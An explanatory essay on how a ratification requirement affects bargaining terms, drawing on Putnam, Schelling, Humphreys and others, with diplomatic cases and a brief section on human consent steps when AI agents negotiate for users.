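# Ratification as bargaining leverage, from treaty negotiations to AI agents

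## How a ratification requirement changes a negotiation

Negotiators often work under a ratification requirement, a rule that a deal binds their side only after another person or body, the ratifier, approves it. A trade minister who signs an agreement then needs the legislature's vote, and a union's bargaining team has to put the contract it reaches with management to the members. Shareholders are the ratifiers in many company takeovers, and a private person can now be one too, by sending an AI system to bargain and reserving the right to approve the deal.

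Having to win approval for a deal may get a side better terms than it would otherwise have had. The other side may try to get the requirement removed, either because it costs them money or because it slows everything down. Political scientists and economists have argued about the effect on terms for decades, but hardly anyone has tested either possibility with AI agents.

### Two levels and a yes-or-no vote

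Much of the vocabulary comes from the study of diplomacy. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) splits a negotiation into two levels. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it. In practice the levels overlap, because negotiators consult their constituents before and during the talks, and the expectation of a refusal can end the talks before anyone votes. Putnam's example is the arms-for-hostages deal between the United States and Iran in the 1980s, which both governments seem to have wanted but which collapsed as soon as the public heard of it.

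Ratification in this broad sense includes the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate. An indebted country's labour unions can also withhold ratification by refusing to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Ratification need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty. Heldt and Mello, in *Two-Level Games in Foreign Policy Analysis*, count even public approval ratings as informal ratification.

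The ratifier cannot improve the deal on its own, because both sides have to approve the identical text. An amendment counts as a rejection unless the other side accepts it too, and that means reopening the talks. Legislatures can depart from this slightly by attaching "reservations" to a treaty. The ratifier therefore compares the proposed deal with its side's no-agreement point, which is what that side is left with if there is no deal. Putnam quotes a US congresswoman, Lynn Martin, who disliked parts of the 1986 tax reform bill but supported it because she was more worried about the existing tax code and a perfect bill was not on offer.

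A side's win-set is the set of deals that would pass a ratification vote. Its size depends heavily on the no-agreement point. The less ratifiers lose without a deal, the fewer deals they will accept. A union member whose household has a second wage can sit out a strike more easily than a sole earner can, and so should be readier to vote a contract down. The voting rule also matters. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 of 100 senators can block a treaty that a simple majority would have passed.

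Disagreement at home can make the win-set larger. Suppose there are two possible deals, A and B, and 45 percent of voters would accept only A, 45 percent would accept only B, and 10 percent would accept either. Each deal would then pass with 55 percent. If instead 90 percent would accept only A and 10 percent would accept either, A would pass unanimously and B would fail, so the more united country's negotiator has one deal that can be ratified instead of two.

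### Shrinking the win-set on a line from 0 to 100

Putnam illustrated the central idea with a small drawing. Two sides, X and Y, are dividing something, and each possible deal is a point on a line. Putnam labelled the points with letters, but this example uses invented numbers because they are easier to follow. The best outcome for X is 0, and the best for Y is 100. X's ratifier will approve any deal up to 70, and Y's ratifier will approve any deal from 30 upwards, so any deal from 30 to 70 can pass on both sides.

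Now suppose Y's side raises its voting threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds, and the least its ratifier will approve rises from 30 to 50. The possible deals now run from 50 to 70, and the ones ruled out were the worst for Y. If negotiators tend to settle halfway, the result moves from 50 to 60. Y's negotiator gains 10 points because Y's ratifier would reject anything below 50.

Encouraged by this result, Y's side then requires unanimity to ratify, which raises its minimum to 80. X's ratifier will still approve no more than 70 for Y, so no deal can pass on both sides, and each gets only what it would have without an agreement.

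The drawing shows only the range of possible deals, and the halfway rule is an added assumption about where in that range the parties settle. How much Y gains by raising its minimum to 50 depends on where they would have settled otherwise. If Y's negotiator would have got 65 anyway, the change may make no difference. If X would have held Y to 35, it gains Y at least 15 points, provided the talks survive. The drawing also leaves out what each side knows. Nobody who knew that X's limit was 70 would choose a minimum of 80, but negotiators often know little about politics on the other side. Putnam reports that at the Bonn economic summit of 1978 they were usually wrong about it. A side can therefore easily set its minimum higher than the other side can accept.

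His example of talks in which no deal could win approval on both sides is the dispute between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, which Argentina invaded in April 1982. Negotiators reached several tentative agreements, he writes, but one capital or the other rejected each for domestic reasons. According to the official British inquiry, the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), officials of the two countries agreed a text in August 1968 under which Britain would recognise Argentine sovereignty once it was satisfied that the islanders' interests were secure. When ministers reported to Parliament that December, Parliament and the press reacted with hostility, and the Cabinet abandoned the text eight days later. Argentina would not accept making a transfer depend on the islanders' wishes.

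In 1980 the British government tried "leaseback", under which Argentina would receive sovereignty over the Falkland Islands and lease them back to Britain. Nicholas Ridley, the minister responsible, told the House of Commons that the islanders' wishes would guide the government, but members on all sides attacked the idea (Hansard, 1980). The islanders' councils asked instead for a freeze of the whole dispute, which Argentina rejected in February 1981. Yet when a British official visited Buenos Aires that June, he found the foreign ministry there well disposed towards leaseback. The diplomats could see a deal, but the people whose approval they needed would not accept it. One speaker in the Commons debate on the inquiry thought that nothing giving Argentina the sovereignty it demanded would ever have satisfied the islanders or the House (Hansard, 1983).

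The case fits the drawing fairly well, but not exactly. London never held a ratification vote on either plan. Ministers backed down because they saw how a vote would go, which counts as ratification only in Putnam's broad sense. Putnam also held that war became "virtually inevitable" once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap. That claim is stronger than the record supports. The committee found that Argentina's military rulers probably decided to invade very late, and that Britain could not have foreseen it. The lack of overlap explains why there was no treaty, but is not enough to explain the war.

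### Deals that fail after the handshake

In the Falklands case the refusals came early. A refusal is worse when it comes after the negotiators have agreed on a deal. Putnam called this involuntary defection, in which a side fails to deliver an agreed deal because its ratifier refused it, not because its negotiator chose to cheat. In a well-known example, the US Congress declined to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that American negotiators had promised to give up. Involuntary defection and cheating can look alike from outside, and a negotiator who no longer wants a deal has a strong incentive to blame the legislature.

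Involuntary defection depends on uncertainty, because negotiators who knew what would pass would never send home a deal that was going to fail. This uncertainty also makes a deal less valuable to the other side. On the line used earlier, a deal at 40 gives Y 40 and X 60. Suppose X thinks there is a four-in-five chance that Y's ratifier will approve it, and that no deal is worth nothing to X. The deal is then worth 0.8 × 60 = 48 to X. To be as well off as with a certain 60, X would have to ask for 75, which leaves Y with 25 and makes ratification even less likely. Putnam pointed out that X also has a motive to exaggerate the doubt to get a better offer. So when Y's negotiator says that the people at home will never accept less, X can answer that the risk of rejection is why it is asking for more.

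### Leverage and protection

A ratifier can give a side leverage, which improves what the other side offers, and protection, which is the chance to refuse a bad deal. Much of the evidence on the subject does not separate these two effects.

A ratification requirement protects Y when the ratifier rejects a bad deal. Suppose Y's negotiator carelessly accepts a deal worth 20 to Y, when having no deal would be worth 30. The ratifier's rejection leaves Y 10 points better off than if the negotiator had been free to sign, even though X's offer never changed. The requirement gives Y leverage when it leads X to make a better offer. For example, X might offer 60 instead of 50 because it knows about the ratifier from the start. The ratifier approves this deal, and may never have rejected one.

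A long list of refused deals is good evidence that a ratification requirement provides protection, but poor evidence that it provides leverage. If anything, the list suggests a lack of leverage, since the other side kept making offers that the ratifier would not take. Finding leverage requires comparing what the other side offers with and without the requirement, everything else being equal, and such pairs of cases are rare. The Falkland Islanders had a good deal of protection, because for years British governments would not hand over the islands without their consent. It is much harder to find leverage in their case, because Argentina went on demanding sovereignty throughout.

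### Where a human can enter an AI agent's negotiation

In bargaining, an AI agent is an AI system that exchanges offers and can accept deals on behalf of a principal, the person or body it acts for. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a test environment in which the principal, here the user, can step in at three points. Before the talks, the user gives the agent guidance. During the talks, the agent can consult the user over a channel that the other side's agent does not see. When the agent accepts a proposal, the deal counts only if the user consents. If the user refuses, the agents resume bargaining, and if they run out of turns without a deal, both sides get 0.

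A negotiation has a ratification requirement only if the user must consent to the final deal. An agent told never to go below $50 is constrained, and one that consults the user may learn more about what they want, but both can still close a deal on their own. These arrangements are easy to confuse in practice because a user who is "in the loop" may be giving instructions, answering questions and approving the final deal. If that user gets a better deal, the reason could be better information rather than the power to refuse.

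*Project Deal* (2026) describes a real marketplace that the AI company Anthropic set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then bargained on those instructions alone, without consulting the employees or asking them to approve deals. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in all. When one participant collected his purchases, he found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. A consent step would have protected him by letting him refuse the purchase, but the experiment could not show whether it would also have given him the leverage to get a lower price. Anthropic added that the set-up does not reflect how it thinks agents should work in the real world.

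A ratification requirement also gives little leverage if the person ratifying has stopped reading. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* reports that repeated requests for approval create friction and that users sometimes tune them out. The company's coding tool therefore lets the user approve a whole plan beforehand and step in later if needed. That may be sensible for programming, but approving a plan before a negotiation instructs the agent and leaves the final deal unratified. A user who clicks yes to everything is a rubber stamp. On the line from 0 to 100, a rubber stamp's win-set is the whole line, so an opponent who knows this can ignore the approval requirement.

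### The rival views

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a visible inability to make concessions can strengthen a negotiator. Political scientists call the resulting claim, that a ratification requirement gets the constrained negotiator better terms, the Schelling conjecture. Sceptics answer that a demanding ratifier can block good deals along with bad ones, and that the other side may insist on better terms to offset the risk of refusal, or walk away. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) models talks in which both negotiators face a ratifier. In the model, a tightly constrained negotiator does better than if neither side were constrained, as long as the other's constraint is low or medium. When the parties lack full information, the opposite can happen.

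Opinions can also differ on whether the other side would want the requirement removed. Putnam thought that every negotiator has an interest in making the opponent's win-set as large as possible, which suggests steady pressure against vetoes. But in one of his own cases, the IMF's 1977 talks with Italy, the IMF negotiator went to the Italian unions and left-wing leaders and reshaped the proposal to win their support. The IMF seemed to have the stronger bargaining position, but he feared that a deal without them would fail. With AI agents, speed may also matter. Two agents may be able to settle in seconds while the human ratifier is asleep, so a counterparty that accepts the terms might still want to avoid the wait.

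## The case that having to win approval at home gets better terms

### A buyer who cannot pay more

The argument starts with ordinary haggling. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller would accept much less. Both would prefer any price between their limits to no sale. But at any such price, at least one of them would settle for something worse rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) concluded that nothing in the situation fixes the price. One of them eventually concedes because he expects that the other will not. To get a good price, a bargainer therefore has to convince the other side that he will not concede.

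A buyer who announces a limit of $16,000 is unlikely to convince a seller who knows the house is worth $20,000 to him. Schelling's solution was for the buyer to make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet, and who would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, has to accept $16,000. The buyer gets a better price because he has given up the option of paying more.

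Schelling thought that bargaining on somebody else's behalf, which is more common than placing such bets, could have the same effect. If a board of directors authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000 and cannot legally meet again for several months, the agent cannot pay more. The officials of a union that wants $2 and expects management to counter with $1.60 can persuade members before the talks that management could afford $2 and that negotiators who come back with much less must be incompetent. Management then faces a strike that the union's leaders can no longer prevent. Schelling's example from government is an executive that negotiates within limits set by law when Congress clearly will not reconvene to change them.

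Of these examples, only the union involves people who could turn down a finished deal. The board and Congress give their instructions in advance, and nobody votes on the result. Schelling did not need to distinguish these cases, because his argument requires only that the negotiator cannot concede and that the other side can see this. But ratifiers are a less rigid constraint than a board that cannot meet to change its instructions, because a legislature or a union's members may eventually accept a deal they had sworn to reject.

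The essay also describes ways around a commitment. The seller could offer the third party in the bet a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet has then only moved the bargaining to another person, and it helps the buyer if that person is hard to reach or has little reason to give way. If the buyer had made bets with many people, dealing with them all might be too expensive. By the same reasoning, a whole legislature should be harder to buy off than one official. An employer facing a union that has roused its members can also insist on secret talks, or replace part of the wage increase with fringe benefits that are hard to convert into a wage, so that the members cannot tell whether their leaders gave in.

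When Schelling reprinted the essay in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he wrote that a negotiator's power "often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions and to meet demands". He was replying to the usual advice from negotiators themselves, which is to pick good people and give them complete flexibility and authority.

Schelling attached several conditions. The other side has to know about the constraint and believe in it, since otherwise the negotiator has given up flexibility for nothing. Such a constraint is hard to establish, and both parties may be unsure how strong it is. His theory also included the risk of stalemate from the start. The other side may be able to commit itself too. If the buyer has committed himself to $16,000, and the seller has committed himself to $19,000 before hearing of it, there will be no sale, although both wanted one. Schelling imagined two people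 bargaining by letter, where each letter binds its author when signed but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. Even if only one side commits itself, it can demand more than the other is able to give.

Schelling's evidence was mostly his own experience. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school. He then spent five years in Europe and Washington working on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, and on other aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw the idea at work. His first-hand experience carries some weight, but he had the idea before he went, and he admitted in the 1956 essay that an observer can seldom tell whether a bargainer is using the tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident.

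### Sixty-seven senators

According to Putnam, a small win-set helps a negotiator by letting them say "I could never get it accepted at home." He quotes an experienced British diplomat who called complaints of this kind the natural thing to say at the start of a tough negotiation. But if everyone makes the complaint, the other side needs some way to check it.

The US Senate is easier to check than most ratifiers, because its voting rule is public and outsiders can count the likely votes. In the 1970s, the United States and Panama negotiated over the Panama Canal, which the United States then controlled. Putnam, drawing on a study by Mark Habeeb and William Zartman, reports that the US Secretary of State told the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. President Jimmy Carter wrote personally to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American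 concessions would seriously endanger the treaty's chances in the Senate.

The canal suited this tactic because nearly all American objections were that Panama was getting too much, so anything Panama gave up made ratification more likely. Carter could therefore use American hardliners as an implicit threat. President Woodrow Wilson could not do the same with the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. Some Americans thought it too harsh on the defeated powers and others thought it too lenient, so a concession that won over one group would have lost the other.

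Pleading domestic trouble can also scare off the other side, which may conclude that no deal will survive the vote. Putnam argues that a negotiator should try to convey both that the deal on the table is sure to pass and that one slightly better for the other side would probably fail. He thought Carter managed this in 1978 with Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, who wanted the United States to free its domestic oil prices. Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit there, and later explained his own political problems to Schmidt in private. Schmidt came to accept that Carter could not free prices immediately but could do it by 1981.

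The Panama case shows that American negotiators used the Senate as an argument. It is weaker evidence that the argument worked, because nobody knows what Torrijos would have settled for if Carter had not needed the Senate's approval. The requirement also had a drawback at home, where the White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements. In his memoirs, quoted by Putnam, Carter called the two-thirds rule an "unhappy and unique feature of our democracy" and wrote that it had defeated many worthy agreements and kept many others from reaching a vote.

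Putnam drew further predictions from the theory. Diplomats from a secure dictatorship should get worse terms than those from a democracy, because nobody believes that public opinion constrains them. A debtor country's leader with a weak position at home should get more out of foreign banks than one with a strong position. Putnam tentatively suggested Argentina's Raúl Alfonsín as an example of the weak leader and Mexico's Miguel de la Madrid as the strong one. A country might even do better to send a clerk than its head of government, who has more means of winning votes at home and so can less easily claim that a deal would fail there. These were conjectures, and later researchers tested some of the theory's predictions statistically.

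### Raising the number of votes

If a ratifier who is hard to please gets better terms, a group should be able to help itself by making its own approval harder to win. In *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, Haller and Holden (1997) studied a large group that has to bargain through an agent. They showed that the group can get a larger share of what is being divided by requiring a supermajority to ratify the deal. The danger is that a minority will then reject a deal that would have benefited the group.

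A more recent model supports their result. In Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining* (2024), two groups divide a fixed sum, and each has its own ratification threshold. A group's total share rises with its threshold and does not depend on how many members it has. The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining*, a news article about the study, gives the example of a treaty between the United States and Mexico when the Senate had 96 members. With a simple majority, Mexico could have looked for 49 senators whose states were easy to satisfy and neglected the rest. Under the two-thirds rule it needed 64, which left less room to play the states off against each other.

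In the model, when only a few members can influence what the group proposes, the other members accept less and the group's total falls, which is a reason not to leave the bargaining to a few. A higher threshold also makes the division inside the group more equal, which is a further advantage for ordinary members.

Whether unanimity is the toughest voting rule depends on the circumstances, as Bond and Eraslan (2006) show in *Bargaining collectively*. In their example, a firm in debt offers its creditors a share of its future cash flow. If the creditors refuse, they liquidate the firm and collect $100. The cash flow will be either $100 or $200, with equal probability, and each creditor has only partial information about which it will be. When a majority decides, a large group of creditors votes much as it would if it knew the cash flow. The firm offers half, which the creditors accept only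 if the cash flow is $200, so they end up with $100 either way. Under unanimity they always reject an offer of half, so the firm has to offer more.

Now suppose that the lower cash flow is $150 instead of $100. If a majority must approve, the firm would offer two-thirds, since two-thirds of $150 is $100 and the creditors would accept it in either case. If every creditor must approve, the firm can offer less than two-thirds and still be sure of a yes. When one refusal is enough to sink a deal, a creditor's yes can make a difference only if all the others have also said yes. That suggests they have seen good news, so she may approve an offer that she would refuse on her own information alone. Creditors in this example therefore get the lowest offer under unanimity, which means Haller and Holden's result holds less reliably where the members are unsure what a deal is worth.

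Groups may also bargain harder for reasons unrelated to the voting threshold. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) models a group that makes offers to an outsider without knowing how little the outsider would accept. Members disagree about how much to risk. A tough offer appeals to all of them partly because the reply reveals the outsider's limit, which leaves them less to disagree about later. Every member therefore favours tougher offers than she would make alone. This makes the talks more likely to fail, and in the model the members respond by giving up their influence step by step until one of them negotiates for everybody.

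### A ratifier who can wait

In Putnam's diagram, a ratifier changes the result only if it would rather have no deal than the deal the negotiators would otherwise have reached. If no deal would be a disaster for everyone, the ratifier approves whatever it receives, and the requirement does not improve the terms. The political scientist Macartan Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification* (2007), objected that this treats every vote as final. When a legislature votes down a trade deal or a peace agreement, the negotiators often go back to the table. A ratifier that expects this may reject an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one.

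Putnam had suggested in a footnote that ratifiers who could see that the other side had room to give more might rationally vote no and wait for a second proposal. He thought this might explain the position of Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the opposition to the Treaty of Versailles. If so, the precedent is not encouraging, because the Senate never ratified the treaty.

Humphreys's model has two negotiators and one ratifier. The negotiators take turns proposing deals. If one negotiator accepts the other's proposal, the ratifier approves or rejects it. Approval ends the game. If either the negotiator or the ratifier rejects the proposal, everyone waits one round for the next one. All three prefer any deal to none, prefer a given deal sooner rather than later, and know what the others want. The ratifier's win-set therefore contains every possible deal, so any effect the ratifier has must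 come from its willingness to wait.

Each negotiator proposes his favorite among the deals that the other negotiator and the ratifier would both accept now rather than wait for the next round's proposal. Whether the ratifier matters depends on what the negotiators would propose without one. If the ratifier would accept either of those proposals immediately rather than wait a round for the other, it changes nothing. But if it prefers one negotiator's proposal enough to wait for it, that negotiator gets a better deal than he would without a ratifier, whether he makes the offer or receives it, and his opponent gets a worse one. Humphreys found exceptions only where the negotiators are very impatient and the thing at stake is hard to divide, in which case both can lose.

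Under this result, a ratifier helps the negotiator whose proposal it prefers, regardless of which side the ratifier belongs to. A legislature that sympathised with the foreign government would therefore help that government. The Schelling conjecture follows only if ratifiers tend to prefer what their own negotiator would propose, which is a reasonable assumption in many cases, but not all.

A ratifier who shares the negotiator's general outlook won't necessarily get him better terms, either. In another of Humphreys's examples, two negotiators bargain over two issues, disagreeing on one and agreeing on the other. A negotiator does best with a ratifier who is more extreme than he is on the disputed issue, provided that the ratifier still prefers any deal to none. On the other issue, he wants a ratifier who agrees with him. Two trade ministers, for instance, might disagree about tariffs but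 both want to leave fishing out of the treaty, while the home minister's parliament wants it included. The foreign minister can then win that parliament's vote by conceding something on fishing, so the home minister gets no better terms on tariffs and has to accept a clause he did not want.

### How patience turns 47 cents into 66

Humphreys also applied the model to the simplest kind of bargaining, in which two people divide a dollar. His formulas don't specify numbers, so suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.9, which makes 50 cents received one round later worth only 45 cents now. Suppose also that there is no ratifier at first.

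Player 1 makes the first proposal. Let *a* be the share that Player 2 receives when Player 1 proposes, and *b* the share that Player 2 receives when he proposes himself. Write δ1 for Player 1's discount factor and δ for Player 2's. Player 1 will offer just enough to stop Player 2 from waiting for his own turn:

*a* = δ*b*

When his turn comes, Player 2 will leave Player 1 just enough to stop her from waiting for hers:

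1 − *b* = δ1(1 − *a*)

Solving the two equations for *a* gives

*a* = δ(1 − δ1) / (1 − δ1δ)

With both discount factors at 0.9, this is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 47%. Player 1 keeps the other 53% because she moves first.

Suppose that a ratifier must approve any deal, that she receives 2% of whatever Player 2 gets, and that her discount factor is 0.95. When Player 1 makes an offer, the ratifier compares 2% of *a* today with 2% of *b* in the next round. The 2% cancels out, so she approves only if *a* is at least 0.95*b*. Player 2 would have accepted 0.9*b*, but Player 1 now needs the ratifier's approval too, so the offer must meet her higher threshold. The value of δ in the formula becomes 0.95, and the result is 0.095 / 0.145, or about 66%. After giving the ratifier her 2%, Player 2 has about 64 cents instead of 47.

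Humphreys says that Player 1 is in effect negotiating directly with the ratifier and can ignore Player 2. He advises negotiators to promise a patient ratifier a share of their takings. With these numbers, Player 2 gains from such a promise as long as he gives away less than about 28% of what he receives.

The formula is very sensitive to the ratifier's patience. With both players at 0.9 and Player 1 proposing, Player 2's side gets the following:

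| Ratifier's discount factor | Share of the dollar for Player 2's side |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or lower | 47% |
| 0.92 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 91% |

These figures depend on how much each person loses by waiting. A ratifier at 0.95 loses 5% of a deal's value with each round of delay. Player 1 loses twice that, 10%, and ends up with about half as much as the other side.

The gain requires the ratifier to have a stake in how the dollar is divided and to be more patient than the negotiator. Her stake can be tiny, but if it is zero she gets nothing from any deal and has no reason to hold out for a better one. An official who countersigns contracts but does not care about the price would give Player 2 no leverage. As for patience, if her discount factor is 0.8, she would approve anything above 0.8*b*, but Player 2 would himself refuse anything below 0.9*b*, so the result stays at 47%. The patience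 condition could easily fail in practice. Union members who go without wages during a strike may well be in more of a hurry than the salaried officials who bargain for them. But a minister who wants a treaty signed before an election may face legislators who are in no hurry.

The model also relies on a refusal leading to another round. If Player 1 could make one final offer and leave, a ratifier who preferred any deal to none would approve it, however patient she was. Player 1 must also know how patient the ratifier is in order to see why 47% is too little.

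When all of this holds, Player 1 offers 66% at the outset, Player 2 accepts, and the ratifier approves the deal. Because she never rejects anything, her voting record looks the same as that of a ratifier who would approve any deal.

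## The case that it brings no gain, or a loss

In Humphreys's and Schelling's examples, the other side improves its offer because it knows what it will take to get a yes. Real negotiators often have to guess, and several arguments against the Schelling conjecture are based on that uncertainty.

### Guessing what will pass

Suppose two sides are dividing 100 points and would split them evenly if neither had a ratifier. One side then acquires a ratifier, and the other side makes a single offer. If the ratifier refuses it, there is no deal, which for now counts as zero for both sides. If the other side knows that the ratifier will accept no less than 70, it offers 70 and keeps 30. The side with the ratifier therefore gets 20 points more than it would have without one.

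Now suppose the other side knows only that her minimum is somewhere between 40 and 80, with every value equally likely. An offer of *x* passes with probability (*x* − 40)/40 and leaves the other side 100 − *x* when it does, so on average the other side gets

(100 − *x*)(*x* − 40) / 40

This is largest when *x* is 70. The offer is the same as before, but it now fails one time in four, so the constrained side averages 0.75 × 70 = 52.5. If the minimum could be anywhere from 20 to 100, the best offer is 60, which passes half the time. The constrained side then averages 30, which is less than it would have gotten with no ratifier.

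| What the other side knows about the minimum | Its best offer | Chance of approval | Average for the constrained side | Average for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratifier | 50 | – | 50 | 50 |
| Exactly 70 | 70 | 100% | 70 | 30 |
| Between 50 and 70 | 70 | 100% | 70 | 30 |
| Between 40 and 80 | 70 | 75% | 52.5 | 22.5 |
| Between 20 and 100 | 60 | 50% | 30 | 20 |

All three ranges in the table are centered on 60, so they differ only in the amount of doubt. A little doubt helps the constrained side. When the range is 50 to 70, the other side would rather offer 70 and be certain of acceptance than offer slightly less and risk a refusal. With more doubt, certainty requires too high an offer, so the other side starts to gamble on a lower one. The constrained side does no better than it would without a ratifier once the range extends about 21 points either side of 60, so a range of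 40 to 80 is already close to the point where the ratifier stops helping.

Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, turned Putnam's theory into a formal model and also got a mixed answer. If the home negotiator knows what will pass and only the foreigners are unsure, a domestic constraint may or may not improve the terms, but it does not make ratification difficult. If the home negotiator is unsure too, deals can fail at home. Even then, Iida found, the constraint may improve the negotiator's average result, as with the 52.5 in the table.

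The other side does badly in every row with a ratifier, so it might prefer to deal with somebody else. If it had to give up another partner worth 25 points to negotiate here, it would still do so for a guaranteed 30 points, but not for an average of 22.5.

The averages also count every refusal as a loss, which may be wrong for the ratifier even if it is fair for a negotiator who comes home with nothing. If she refuses 70 because having no deal is worth 75 to her, she loses nothing by refusing. In the widest range, the offer is 60. She accepts it half the time and otherwise keeps a no-agreement point that averages 80. By her own valuation she averages 70, while an unconstrained negotiator would have signed for 50. Much of that difference comes from being protected against a deal worse than no agreement, since she would have averaged 60 without any talks. The figure of 30 is right only if her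 side has nothing to fall back on and she refuses anyway, out of pride or because she misjudged the alternative.

### Why asking the ratifier may not help

A negotiator who does not know what parliament will accept may learn nothing by asking, as Kibris (2010) explains in *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure*. In the model, the ratifier can send messages before the negotiators settle, but both negotiators hear them. In the earlier example, a ratifier who would accept 45 and one who would refuse anything below 75 both want the other side to believe the higher figure. Both would therefore send the same message, and Kibris shows that under certain assumptions neither negotiator learns anything from it. In that case, talking beforehand does not reduce the risk of losing the vote, though not every poorly informed negotiator will lose it.

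Turkey's parliament surprised two governments in this way on 1 March 2003, when it refused to approve an agreement that would have let 62,000 American troops deploy through south-eastern Turkey to open a northern front against Iraq. According to Kibris, the majority thought the deal allowed too many troops and offered too little compensation for expected economic losses and too few guarantees about the future of the Iraqi Kurds. Three weeks earlier, parliament had voted to let American advance parties in to modernise ports and airports. The head of the Turkish negotiating team, Deniz Bölükbaşı, later wrote that the earlier vote had misled both sides. When parliament refused the agreement, ships carrying 35,000 American soldiers were waiting off the coast.

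Turkish leaders talked about submitting the deal again, but the Bush administration changed its war plans instead. A refusal can bring a better offer only if the other side needs the deal enough to resume negotiating, and the United States had another way to fight the war. If the members of parliament preferred to stay out of the war, their vote protected them, but it did not get Turkey a better agreement.

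Negotiators often seem to know their own parliaments poorly. Kibris quotes the sociologist Peter Evans, who found in a set of case studies that negotiators did not judge their own domestic politics much more accurately than the other side's. Denmark's prime minister, Poul Schlüter, did not expect his parliament to reject the Single European Act in 1986. When it did, he had to call a referendum to save his government.

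Kibris's own results partly answer this objection. Bargaining theorists usually find that a cautious negotiator gets worse terms, because she settles for less to avoid a breakdown. But in Kibris's model, when the negotiator does not know what will pass at home, a legislature more hawkish than she is prefers her to be risk-averse. The more hawkish the legislature, the more risk-averse it wants her to be, because a negotiator who fears losing the vote has good reason to hold out for terms that the legislature is likely to accept.

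### When both sides have to win approval

The examples so far give a ratifier to only one side. If each side's ratifier insists on at least 40 of the 100 points, the possible deals run from 40 to 60, and the midpoint is still 50. Neither side has gained, and both now risk a failed vote. If both ratifiers insist on at least 55, no deal is possible.

Tarar's model of this situation suggests that leverage depends on being more constrained than the other side, and that incomplete information can reverse even that advantage. The model also has an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that neither side would change on its own, in which delay leaves both sides worse off than if neither had been constrained. This might happen if each side suspects the other of exaggerating its troubles at home and waits to see whether the other will give way. But Tarar found that incomplete information does not always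 remove the advantage of a high constraint, so the objection is only that the advantage is unreliable.

Leaders can also constrain themselves, for example by promising voters a certain result before the talks begin. Suppose two leaders would otherwise split 100 points evenly. If only one of them promises her voters 60, the other gives way and takes 40. If both promise 60, they eventually settle on 50 each, but each loses 5 points because of the delay and the broken promises. Each leader does better by promising whatever the other does, getting 60 instead of 50 if the other makes no promise, and 45 instead of 40 if the other promises too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both leaders promise and end up with 45, although they would have had 50 if neither had promised.

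Secret talks would be one solution, since a leader who cannot reveal her demands cannot publicly commit to them. In Schelling's essay, an employer wanted secrecy to weaken the union, but here both sides would benefit from it.

The dilemma depends on leaders being able to break their promises for a modest penalty. If they could not break them at all, and both leaders promised 60, there would be no deal and neither side would get anything. A leader who saw the other commit first would then do better to stay flexible and take 40, so the outcome would depend on who commits first.

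A constitutional rule such as the Senate's two-thirds vote is less exposed to this problem, because nobody adopts it anew for each negotiation. Groups that raise their own voting thresholds to get better terms are more exposed, because the supermajority requirement that Haller and Holden describe may work well only until the other side adopts one too.

### One offer and no second vote

In the 100-point example, everyone knew the ratifier's minimum was 70, and she received exactly 70. If having no deal would also have been worth 70 to her, the negotiation left her no better off. Her veto raised the offer from 50 to 70, but the other side kept everything the deal added.

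*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) examines how much a ratifier can lose from having only a yes-or-no vote. It models local referendums in which an official who wants to spend as much as possible, such as a school superintendent, writes the only proposal. If the voters reject it, they get whatever the law prescribes. As an invented example, suppose the deciding voter would like a school budget of $6 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If a no vote would leave the schools with nothing, she will approve anything up to $12 million. If it would leave them with $4 million, she will approve at most $8 million.

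Voters can therefore be better off with less to vote on. In the example, the voter gains if the school board may spend $4 million without asking her, because the board can no longer threaten her with closed schools. Romer and Rosenthal saw a way to test this in Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval only for spending above a legal limit. The limit depended on what the district had spent in 1916 and rose by 6 percent a year, and in many districts it was zero. The theory predicts higher budgets in districts with low limits, other things being equal. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the test when they published the article.

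They also imagined a highway department that proposes to demolish a bridge and build a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend on its replacement, although the ideal size of the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. In their example with three voters, if the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a new one so expensive that all three would have preferred a cheaper one.

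An outside party that could make one final offer to a legislature or a union would have the same kind of power. A ratifier who would do badly without an agreement would gain very little from her veto. Romer and Rosenthal acknowledged the limits of their model, which assumes a single vote, full information and no second proposal. Humphreys's ratifier, by contrast, can reject a deal and wait for talks to resume, so she can win better terms even when she prefers any deal to none.

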